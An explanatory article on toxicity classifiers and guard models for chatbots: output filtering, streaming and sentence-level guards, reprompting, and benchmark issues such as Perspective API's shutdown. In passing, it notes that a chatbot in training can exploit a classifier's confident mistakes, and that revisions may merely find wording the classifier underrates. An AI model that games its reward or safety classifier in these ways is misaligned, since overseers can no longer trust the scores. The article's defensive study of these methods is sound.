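# Toxicity classifiers in chatbots: reinforcement learning, reprompting and output filtering compared

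## Toxicity classifiers and the three places they act in a chatbot

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text, usually from 0 to 1, on how likely people are to find it rude, hateful or threatening. News sites and social platforms adopted these classifiers in the late 2010s to sort readers' comments. Chatbot developers now use them, along with larger successors called guard models, to keep their chatbots from insulting or threatening users. Developers can use the score when training the chatbot, when filtering its finished replies, or when prompting it to replace a rejected reply.

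Suppose a traveller types into a railway company's chatbot: "You useless piece of junk, you booked me on the wrong day again." The chatbot, which learned to write from a great deal of web text, drafts a reply in the same tone, calling the traveller an idiot who cannot read a calendar. With output filtering, a classifier scores the draft at, say, 0.93, which is above the limit the developer chose, so the traveller sees a canned reply instead: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This blocks the insult but leaves the booking uncorrected. With reprompting, the system returns the draft to the chatbot with the classifier's verdict and asks for another version. After a slightly longer wait, the traveller sees an apology and a question about the right date. With reinforcement learning, the developer used the classifier months earlier, during training. The chatbot wrote many thousands of practice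 replies, and the classifier's score went into the reward (the number that training pushes upward), so insulting replies received a lower reward than civil ones. The chatbot now most likely answers the traveller civilly at the first attempt, without a classifier running.

The words "most likely" are needed because a chatbot has no single answer to a given message. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and draws one of them at random, in proportion to those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply y to a message x is the product of the steps:

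p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If all the insulting replies to the traveller's message have a combined probability of 2%, then one in fifty travellers who send it will receive an insult. Among 25 travellers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Output filtering intercepts insulting replies after the chatbot generates them, without changing these probabilities. Reprompting adds the rejected draft and the classifier's result to x, the text on which the probabilities depend. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's internal parameters, which changes the probabilities for every message, including those for which nobody wanted a change.

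### From human ratings to a score

All three methods depend on what the classifier learned from its raters. To build a classifier, a developer collects comments and asks several people whether each one is toxic. In the Civil Comments data, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, usually 3 to 10 people rated each comment, though some comments had far more raters. If 7 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, the classifier is trained to predict 70% for it.

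The developer then fits a model to those targets. Let q be the share of raters who object to a comment and s the model's score for it. A common training loss is the cross-entropy, −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)], which is lowest when s = q. By minimizing this loss over millions of comments, the model learns to estimate the share of raters who would object to a text it has never seen.

The best-known classifier of this type is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that reads raw bytes instead of words from a fixed vocabulary, which makes abuse harder to disguise with misspellings and emojis. They trained it on 38 million human-labelled records in many languages, heavily skewed towards English. The standard version has about 102 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot,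 so it is fast enough to check text as it comes in.

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Customers decide how to use the scores. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, found that a website might warn commenters before they post, sort comments for its human moderators, or publish every comment below a certain score without anyone reading it first.

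The score expresses the probability that people will perceive a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of "You are an idiot", for which a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters overlook, and a chatbot trained with this score as its reward will learn to avoid the insult more strongly than the threat.

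*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning one-size-fits-all classifiers, including Perspective, to individual people could raise their accuracy by 86% on average. This suggests that a single toxicity score averages over readers who want quite different things.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats it as meaningful because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, adjusting its outputs to match observed frequencies. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real stream of text resembles. If a score of 0.8 is the correct probability of toxicity in an even mix, the odds are 4 to 1. In a stream where only 2% of texts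 are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, and the probability drops to between 7 and 8%. The score is still useful for ranking texts, but it can be badly wrong as the probability that a text in a chatbot's live traffic is toxic.

Perspective has two further limitations that matter particularly for chatbots. Hartmann and colleagues note that it scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit missing from the published documentation, so the later paragraphs of a long reply would not have been scored. It also scores text without its conversational context, so "Yes, they all deserve it" gets the same score whether it answers a question about prize-winners, where it is harmless, or one about refugees, where it is vicious.

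### Thresholds and errors

To act on a score, a developer has to pick a threshold above which a reply counts as toxic. Much research uses 0.5. In the GitHub discussion, a developer of another classifier suggested 0.7 as a starting point, to be moved according to which kind of mistake does more damage. A harmless text that the classifier flags is a false positive. A toxic text that it lets through is a miss. Three figures summarise the balance between them:

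- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic.
- Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and comes out low if either is low.

If 200 of 10,000 replies from the railway chatbot are toxic, a classifier with 80% recall catches 160 and misses 40. If it also flags just 1% of the 9,800 harmless replies, that adds 98 false positives. Precision is then 160 out of 258, or 62%, and F1 is 0.70, so more than a third of the blocked replies are harmless. Raising the threshold would let some of those replies through but miss more toxic ones.

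A benchmark with many bad examples makes a classifier look better than it will on a chatbot's ordinary traffic, where bad replies are rare. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and found 27 of a random 1,000 to be unsafe. On that sample, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22, meaning that every post it flagged was unsafe but it missed most of the unsafe posts. The best general-purpose model they tested, working from Bluesky's written policy, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. The same model had an F1 of 0.92 on a different 1,000 posts, most of which were unsafe. The exact figures for the random sample are uncertain because it had so few unsafe posts, but the lower F1 there is consistent with the earlier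 arithmetic.

Machine-written text may also be harder to judge. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared Perspective's judgements with those of three of the paper's researchers and found that they agreed on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 passages by the language model GPT-2. The samples are small, but there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on human comments to be as accurate on a chatbot's prose. Its errors also fall unevenly across dialects and social groups.

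### Guard models and written policies

Since 2023 chatbot developers have moved towards guard models, which are language models trained to label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, given the conversation and a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard series is an early example, and WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma are similar. The input includes the question as well as the answer, which removes the problem of judging text in isolation. The policy usually covers weapons, crime, self-harm and private data as well as toxicity, so a guard model's F1 score measures performance across the whole policy and is only a loose guide to how well the model catches insults.

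The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one such model in unusual detail. The model's input contains the task, the policy, the list of categories, the dialogue and the required output format. Hate speech, insults, harassment and threats fall under a category named "Unethical Acts", along with misinformation and defamation. The training set held more than 1.19 million examples, some labeled by humans and others by larger Qwen models.

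Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" covers text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. To find such cases, the team trained a strict and a loose version of the guard on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, ran both over data that neither had seen, and marked the texts on which they conflicted. A developer can then run the finished guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. The Qwen team's F1 scores on chatbot replies, in percent, look like this for four public test sets:

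| Test set | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | WildGuard 7B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 45.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 89.8 |

The spread down each column is wider than most of the gaps between models. Much of it reflects disagreement over what counts as unsafe, and the clearest evidence comes from the team's tests on user messages. On the Aegis set, whose annotators were strict, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Changing only how the model treated borderline cases therefore moved its score by more than 12 points on each set. The team found the inconsistency milder for replies, and suspects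 that some data sets label a risky question safe because a safe answer is possible, while others label it unsafe.

Test sets with the same name may not measure the same thing. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) also tested existing guards on SafeRLHF data. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 89.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 88.6, about twice Llama Guard 3's score in the Qwen report. The two teams cite different papers for the data, and most likely they used different releases or converted the original labels to "safe" and "unsafe" differently. For someone choosing a guard, F1 scores are therefore comparable within one team's table but hardly at all between tables.

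Most guards predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues' own guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and compares the two. Its average F1 over six test sets was 84.9, against 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard 8B, so the gain is slight. The gap was wider on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, where LLaDA-Guard was right 88% of the time, Qwen3Guard 80% and WildGuard 77%. Llama Guard 3 was right on 95% of these, but its average F1 was lower, at 78. LLaDA-Guard's confidence also matched its actual accuracy more closely. This matters when moving a threshold, and also when using the score as a reward, because a chatbot in training can exploit confident mistakes.

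A hostile question, like the angry traveller's, can affect a guard's verdict on a polite answer, even though the guard should judge only the reply. Lek and colleagues measured this leakage from prompt to verdict and found that it changed the decision in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and 6% for LLaDA-Guard. A filter with heavy leakage would block civil replies to rude people, where they are most useful.

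Other recent work lets the developer supply the policy at run time, so a children's game and a crime-fiction site can use the same guard with different rules. *RePolicy* (2026) lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 among the guards that judge a text against stated criteria. Model size also seems to be becoming less of an obstacle. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters whose overall F1 of 90.3 is within a fraction of a point of the scores of models with 20 and 26 billion.

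Older guards adapt poorly to this arrangement. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. Training on one fixed policy appears to have made it worse at applying another. For the general models, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

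Long policies remain difficult even for strong models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average and asked models to name every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best overall of the models tested, named exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules stood alone, in 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and in 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. OpenAI's larger open guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. This task is much harder than toxicity filtering, which needs only a single yes or no, because a typical case had about six broken rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. When the guard judged one rule at a time, its score on rules with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

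The types of error may matter more to chatbot developers than the percentages. Models often matched a keyword regardless of who was speaking, and treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as ones it endorsed. A reply that repeats the traveller's insult to object to it is prone to this error.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

A classifier can also measure how toxic a language model is, and much of the older evidence on all three methods comes from one such measurement. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt for a language model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic, with scores of at least 0.5. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every one.

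Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores at least 0.5. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48. GPT-3, a much larger model, was no better, at 0.52 and 0.50. On toxic prompts, each model produced at least one toxic continuation nearly 90% of the time.

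Both metrics measure the worst of many draws, and readers easily mistake them for the rate at which a user meets toxic text. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 0.48 would correspond to a risk of roughly 2.6% per continuation. Both metrics also rise with the number of draws. The railway chatbot, with 2% insulting replies, would have a probability of toxicity of 18% over ten draws and 40% over 25. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses ten, so its figures are not comparable with the original ones. It also reports the average toxicity of all continuations, which is closer to what a typical user would see.

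The prompts are halves of sentences from the web rather than messages to an assistant. They work well enough for testing whether a method reduces toxic text in general, but are less useful for testing how a modern chatbot answers someone who has just insulted it.

### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will not help users migrate, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this type. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data for such models.

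Those results were already hard to compare before the shutdown, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers and often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford. The toxicity figures changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity published months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical outputs. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh score with an old method's published score would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's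 update.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring everything at once, but nobody will be able to do this after 31 December. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on Perspective will become irreproducible because no one will be able to recover or verify a score. Their paper is forceful advocacy for publicly governed measurement tools, but the rescoring experiments support this conclusion. A comparison is still useful if one team scored all its methods at about the same time, but rankings assembled from several papers and years have very little value. Absolute scores apply only to the version of the model running when they were produced.

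Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets. They advise using it only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers, which researchers can download and keep. The obvious substitutes for Perspective also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service may change without a change of name, as Perspective's did. With a guard model, whoever writes the policy prompt defines toxicity, and few researchers track versions of their prompts.

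## Filtering a reply during or after generation

An output filter doesn't require retraining the chatbot, so a company can add one to a chatbot it rents over the internet. The filter can replace a bad reply with a fixed message, request new replies until one passes, or stop a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. The choice affects how much toxic text gets through and what the user sees.

### Blocking a finished reply

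In the simplest version, the chatbot writes its whole reply to a temporary buffer that the user cannot see, and the classifier scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the user receives a canned reply instead. Microsoft's cloud filter returns an error, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, and the company running the chatbot has to turn that error into a message.

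A person wrote the canned reply in advance, so toxic text can reach the user only if the classifier misses it. However, the canned reply leaves the user's question unanswered, and the user loses a good answer whenever the classifier flags one by mistake.

Filtering whole replies also makes the user wait, because the filter cannot start until the chatbot has finished writing. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the average reply had 160 tokens, which takes four seconds to write at 40 tokens a second, and the user sees nothing during that time. The check itself took an average of 36 milliseconds with a guard of 4 billion parameters, which nobody would notice.

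### Drawing another reply

Resampling relies on the fact that a chatbot draws its words at random, so a second reply to the same message may be civil when the first was toxic. If each reply to a given message is toxic with probability p, and the replies are drawn independently, the probability that all K replies are toxic is pᴷ. With p = 0.2 and K = 4, this is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one time in 625. If the system stops at the first civil reply, it generates only about 1.25 replies on average.

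This calculation assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 first drafts, 200 are toxic and 40 of those get through, along with 792 of the 800 harmless ones. Each new round of drafts passes the filter in the same proportions, so 40 out of every 832 replies that users see are toxic. That is 4.8%, thirty times the figure for a perfect classifier, and extra draws will not lower it. Sending a canned reply instead of redrawing would give a slightly lower rate, 4.0%, because each redraw can let another toxic reply through. Once K is more than a few, improving the classifier helps far more than raising K.

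*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to decide when to stop generating replies. One is to continue until a reply scores below the toxicity threshold. For some prompts this might never happen, so the rule must accept a failed reply with some small probability. If that probability is one in 100 million, a bad enough prompt could take 100 million attempts on average. The other way is to generate exactly K replies and return the one with the lowest toxicity score. This always finishes, but if all K replies are toxic, the user still gets a toxic reply.

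Under either rule, the user sees an ordinary reply, with no sign of the rejected drafts. The reply arrives later because the system cannot show a draft before checking it. Generating all K drafts at once shortens the wait but always uses K times the computation of a single draft.

### A test of resampling from 2021

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, combined the two rules in an experiment on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The system drew up to four continuations of each prompt and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scored of the four. The scores came from a small language model called BERT, which the team had trained on the Civil Comments ratings. They measured the results with Perspective, so that the same classifier would not be both filter and judge. On the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark, the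 results were:

| Type of prompt | Probability of toxicity, unfiltered | Probability of toxicity, filtered | Expected maximum toxicity, unfiltered | Expected maximum toxicity, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Non-toxic | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| No prompt | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

For comparison, the team retrained the model from scratch on only the least toxic 22% of its training documents. This lowered the probability of toxicity to 0.41 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones. The filter alone did better, and it doesn't require retraining the language model. Combining the filter with retraining lowered the probabilities to 0.08 and 0.01. Human raters found the filtered text as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered text.

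The filter still failed on nearly a third of the toxic prompts. One reason is that p varies widely between prompts. A sentence that breaks off halfway through an insult has few civil endings. If 90% of the possible endings are toxic, all four draws will be toxic 66% of the time, and the system then returns one of them. A developer can avoid this by showing a canned reply when every draw fails.

The metric also magnifies the remaining toxicity because it records the worst of 25 continuations. With a perfect classifier and a prompt with p = 0.5, each filtered continuation has a 6% chance of being toxic, but the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 80%. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, the drop from 0.87 to 0.31 would mean that the risk per continuation fell from about 7.8% to 1.5%.

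Some of the remaining failures occurred because the BERT filter could not remove text that only Perspective scored as toxic. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the continuations and found that, after strong detoxification, most of those with Perspective scores above 0.75 were false positives. For example, a beer tasting note from a model that combined the filter with cleaned training data scored 0.90. As a filter removes more toxic text, errors make up a larger share of what the measuring classifier still flags.

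### Showing text before or after the check

Most chatbots stream their replies, displaying the words as they write them. If a filter judges only finished replies, the developer must either hold the reply back or accept an "exposure window" in which unsafe text may already be on the screen (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*).

Cloud providers let their customers choose whether to hold back text until it has been filtered. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode that holds back each chunk of a reply until the guard has scanned it, so the text arrives in bursts, with a short delay before each one. Microsoft has a similar default and also offers an asynchronous filter, which checks the text without delaying its display. When Microsoft (2023) introduced this option, it warned that some harmful passages might reach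 users before the filter could react, and restricted it to approved customers. According to *content streaming*, a copy of Microsoft's Azure documentation, all customers can now turn it on, and the filter's results arrive with a delay, in steps of up to about 1,000 characters.

A thousand characters is a long paragraph for a user to see before the classifier flags it. The application can then leave the partial reply in place or replace it with a canned one. If the application replaces it, the user sees the reply disappear midway, possibly after reading the worst of it.

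Stopping a reply late is of little use against toxicity. Instructions for making a weapon become more dangerous with each step, so cutting them off after the first sentence prevents most of the harm, but an insult takes only a word or two. If the railway chatbot has already called the traveller an idiot, deleting the rest of the sentence changes very little. A streaming filter for insults therefore needs at least a short buffer between the chatbot and the screen. The buffer also allows rollback, a form of reprompting in which the system deletes the flagged stretch and has the chatbot criticise and rewrite it.

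### Labelling every token

To stop a reply partway through, a guard has to classify unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming version of its guard, Stream Qwen3Guard, that does this. It is a Qwen3 language model with an added classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a label. As each token of the reply arrives, the head labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. A second head does the same for the user's message before the chatbot starts to answer.

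Training such a head requires knowing where each unsafe reply goes wrong, and most data sets label only the reply as a whole. The team located the turning point automatically:

1. They cut an unsafe reply off after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. The full-reply version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed texts. If at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
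3. A much larger Qwen model then judged the cut-off text alone, without guessing what might follow. This removed candidates that looked bad only because the continuing models tended to write harmful text anyway.
4. The first token to fail both tests marked the turning point. It and every later token received the reply's original label, and everything before it counted as safe.

A single odd word can still trigger the head, so the system flags a reply only after two consecutive bad tokens. This reduces false alarms but delays the flag by one token. Without a buffer, the first bad token is already on the screen when the system flags the reply.

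Judging partial text is somewhat less accurate than judging full replies. On English replies, the full-reply guard with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 83.9 and the streaming version 81.1. Across all its tests, the team estimates the loss at about two points. However, the streaming version reads each token only once. A full-reply guard could imitate it by rereading the whole reply every time 32 more tokens arrive, but it would then process a total of 1,760 tokens for a 320-token reply.

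The team also tested the timing of the guard's flags. Human annotators marked the sentence in which each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial, and the guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of cases. Kavumba and colleagues, who reused the test, point out that the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the replies, so a guard that flagged every reply in its opening sentence would have scored higher than Stream Qwen3Guard. The test also contained no harmless replies, so false alarms could not lower a guard's score. Replies that begin with the model's written-out reasoning were harder, and the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

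Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results from a finer test in *NExT-Guard*, for which annotators marked the individual unsafe tokens in 300 replies. Stream Qwen3Guard and SCM-7B, another guard of the same kind, tended to step in before the first unsafe token appeared. The researchers attribute this to alarming keywords, which set the guards off regardless of context. A guard that reacts to a keyword will also stop harmless replies that contain it.

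Their alternative needs no labels for individual tokens. It reads the internal state of a full-reply guard through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the state into many features. The team picked around 32 features that were much more active on unsafe examples than on safe ones, and their system stops a reply when the weighted sum of these features crosses a threshold. In the timing test, it stopped replies close to the marked tokens. Its average F1 on replies was 84.3, against 75.7 for Stream Qwen3Guard, but nearly all of that lead came from SafeRLHF, a test set on which scores have varied widely between teams. On BeaverTails, it scored three points lower than Stream Qwen3Guard.

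### Checking a sentence at a time

Yu and colleagues argue that a token is too small a unit to judge and a full reply is too large. Their guard, SentGuard, checks a reply after every sentence. While it checks one sentence, the chatbot writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. If a sentence fails, the displayed text stops at the last approved sentence, and a canned reply may follow.

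Running the chatbot and the guard in parallel removes most of the delay. In the team's simulation, an average reply had 16 chunks of about 10 tokens each, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. At 160 tokens a second, however, the chatbot takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next chunk, so each check finishes in time and only the last one adds to the wait. The added delay is 36 milliseconds, the same as for a single check at the end, plus the short wait for the first chunk. At 320 tokens a second, the guard starts to fall behind and the added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds.

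Frequent checks also give a guard more chances to be wrong. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, and the errors were independent, 16 checks would interrupt 15% of harmless replies. Yu and colleagues therefore counted a harmless reply as a false positive if the guard flagged it at any point. The table shows their results on two test sets, in percent:

| Guard | BeaverTails: unsafe replies caught within two sentences | BeaverTails: harmless replies flagged | WildGuardTest: unsafe replies caught within two sentences | WildGuardTest: harmless replies flagged |
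|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5 | 7.9 | 88.7 | 4.5 |
| Stream Qwen3Guard 8B | 76.6 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, full-reply version | 79.8 | 14.0 | 71.5 | 7.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.5 | 23.8 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.6 | 9.9 | 63.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | 24.6 | 39.4 | 16.3 |

Across the team's five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. It judges complete replies about as well as its rivals, with an average F1 of 88.7 compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard. Its advantage in catching unsafe replies early comes from training on unfinished text. A version trained only on complete replies caught 61.3% of WildGuardTest's unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the final version. GPT-5.5, a far larger general-purpose model not specially trained for this task, interrupted about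 a quarter of the harmless BeaverTails replies.

Faster detection improves these figures whether or not the reply had turned unsafe by its second sentence. On SafeRLHF, where SentGuard was fastest, it also interrupted 15.2% of harmless replies. These results, like the F1 scores of other guard models, cover a whole safety policy and not just toxicity.

### Forecasting the rest of the reply

The guards described so far check whether the text has already become unsafe. StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues built at the company SB Intuitions, predicts how harmful the reply is likely to become. Suppose the railway chatbot has written "People who book the wrong day are usually". The earlier guards should label this safe because it contains no insult yet, but a forecasting guard should give it a high harm score if most of the likely endings are insults.

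The quantity that StreamGuard estimates is an expected value:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[h(x, y₁…yₜ, z)]

Here x is the user's message, y₁…yₜ are the tokens so far, z is a possible ending, and h is the score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives the completed reply. Averaging over all possible endings is impossible, so the StreamGuard team sampled 16 for each partial reply, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, and had Qwen3Guard judge them. If 12 endings score 1 and four score 0, the training target is 0.75. The Qwen team also generated endings, but used them to find a single turning point, with a hard label on either side, instead of using the average as the target. Because StreamGuard's targets belong to stretches of text rather than token positions, developers can reuse them for guards that split words into tokens differently.

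With 8 billion parameters on each side, and Stream Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, the gains were modest:

- Average F1 on replies was 81.9 for StreamGuard and 80.4 for Stream Qwen3Guard.
- On the 813 unsafe replies from the Qwen team's timing test, StreamGuard stepped in by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9%.
- It missed 4.9% of those replies altogether, compared with 7.9%.
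- On harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones, the false positive rates were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

The fall in missed replies is the most useful of these results. The timing result is weaker evidence because any flag before the end of the marked sentence counted as on time, however early it came. The smaller Stream Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 of 81.0, which is higher than the larger version's and less than a point below StreamGuard's. The guards in the comparison took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than the chatbots they were paired with took to write another token, so speed is not an obstacle.

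Pushing for earlier warnings does lead to more false alarms. A version trained on the worst of the sampled endings instead of the average warned on time in 95.1% of cases, but false positives rose to 6.8% and F1 fell to 79.0. Training on the mildest ending had the opposite effect, with 82.5% on time and 4.1% false positives.

A forecast also depends on which models supplied the endings. StreamGuard was on time in 93.8% of cases with endings from a single Llama model, and in 85.9% with endings from a single Qwen model. A chatbot that usually recovers from an awkward opening could therefore have its replies stopped because other models would have finished them badly. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasting to prevent such interruptions. When its token-level guard raises an alarm, a second check predicts how the reply will continue, and the system stops the chatbot only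 if both classify the reply as unsafe.

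## Reprompting the chatbot with the classifier's verdict

Reprompting puts the rejected draft and the classifier's verdict into the prompt. This gives the chatbot a hint of what was wrong with its first attempt, which a redraw does not. Like output filtering, reprompting doesn't require retraining the chatbot.

### The loop

Most versions follow the same steps:

1. The chatbot writes a draft, which the user does not see.
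2. The classifier scores the draft. If the score is below the threshold, the user receives the draft and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, a template turns the score into words, for example "This reply scores 0.93 for insult."
4. The system sends the chatbot the user's message, the draft and the verdict, asks for a revision, and returns to step 2.
5. After n rounds the system gives up and shows either the least toxic draft or a canned reply.

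A redraw is another sample from p(y | x). A revision is a sample from p(y | x, yᵢ, cᵢ), where yᵢ is the rejected draft and cᵢ is the classifier's verdict on it. The prompt for a revision therefore includes the fact that the draft failed, the kind of toxicity the classifier found and the score it gave. It also includes whatever was useful in the draft, such as the correct date of the traveller's booking.

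This matters most for prompts that nearly always lead to toxic replies, such as the earlier example in which 90% of the possible replies were toxic and four draws all failed 66% of the time. If the verdict lowers the risk to 20% for each revision, the first draft and three revisions would all fail with probability 0.9 × 0.2³, or 0.7%. The verdict's actual effect has to be measured. It could even raise the risk, because language models tend to continue in the style of their prompt and the prompt now contains an insult.

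### CRITIC and the need for an outside verdict

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test, ran the loop on two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and text-davinci-003. Perspective scored each draft for overall toxicity and for six narrower attributes. The system put the highest-scoring attribute into a fixed sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". It stopped as soon as overall toxicity fell below 10%, or after four rounds.

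The team used 1,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with 25 continuations for each. They also ran a version in which the language model itself estimated the toxicity scores instead of Perspective:

| Model and method | Probability of toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.192 | 0.325 | 14.54 |
| ChatGPT with Perspective's verdict | 0.040 | 0.173 | 15.66 |
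| ChatGPT with its own verdict | 0.223 | 0.339 | 17.33 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.210 | 0.344 | 13.97 |
| text-davinci-003 with Perspective's verdict | 0.045 | 0.180 | 14.43 |
| text-davinci-003 with its own verdict | 0.227 | 0.353 | 15.16 |

Reprompting ChatGPT with Perspective's verdict reduced its probability of toxicity by 79%. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would be a drop from about 0.85% to 0.16% per continuation. Perplexity rose slightly, so the text became a little less predictable, and the variety of wording hardly changed. Most of the improvement came within two or three rounds. When the models rated their own output instead, both ended up slightly more toxic than without reprompting.

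Perspective both guided the revisions and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from wording that Perspective scores as less toxic than it is. Welbl and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate classifiers for the two tasks. Gou and colleagues also list reinforcement learning methods with similar final scores, but those methods started from GPT-2, which was far more toxic than ChatGPT.

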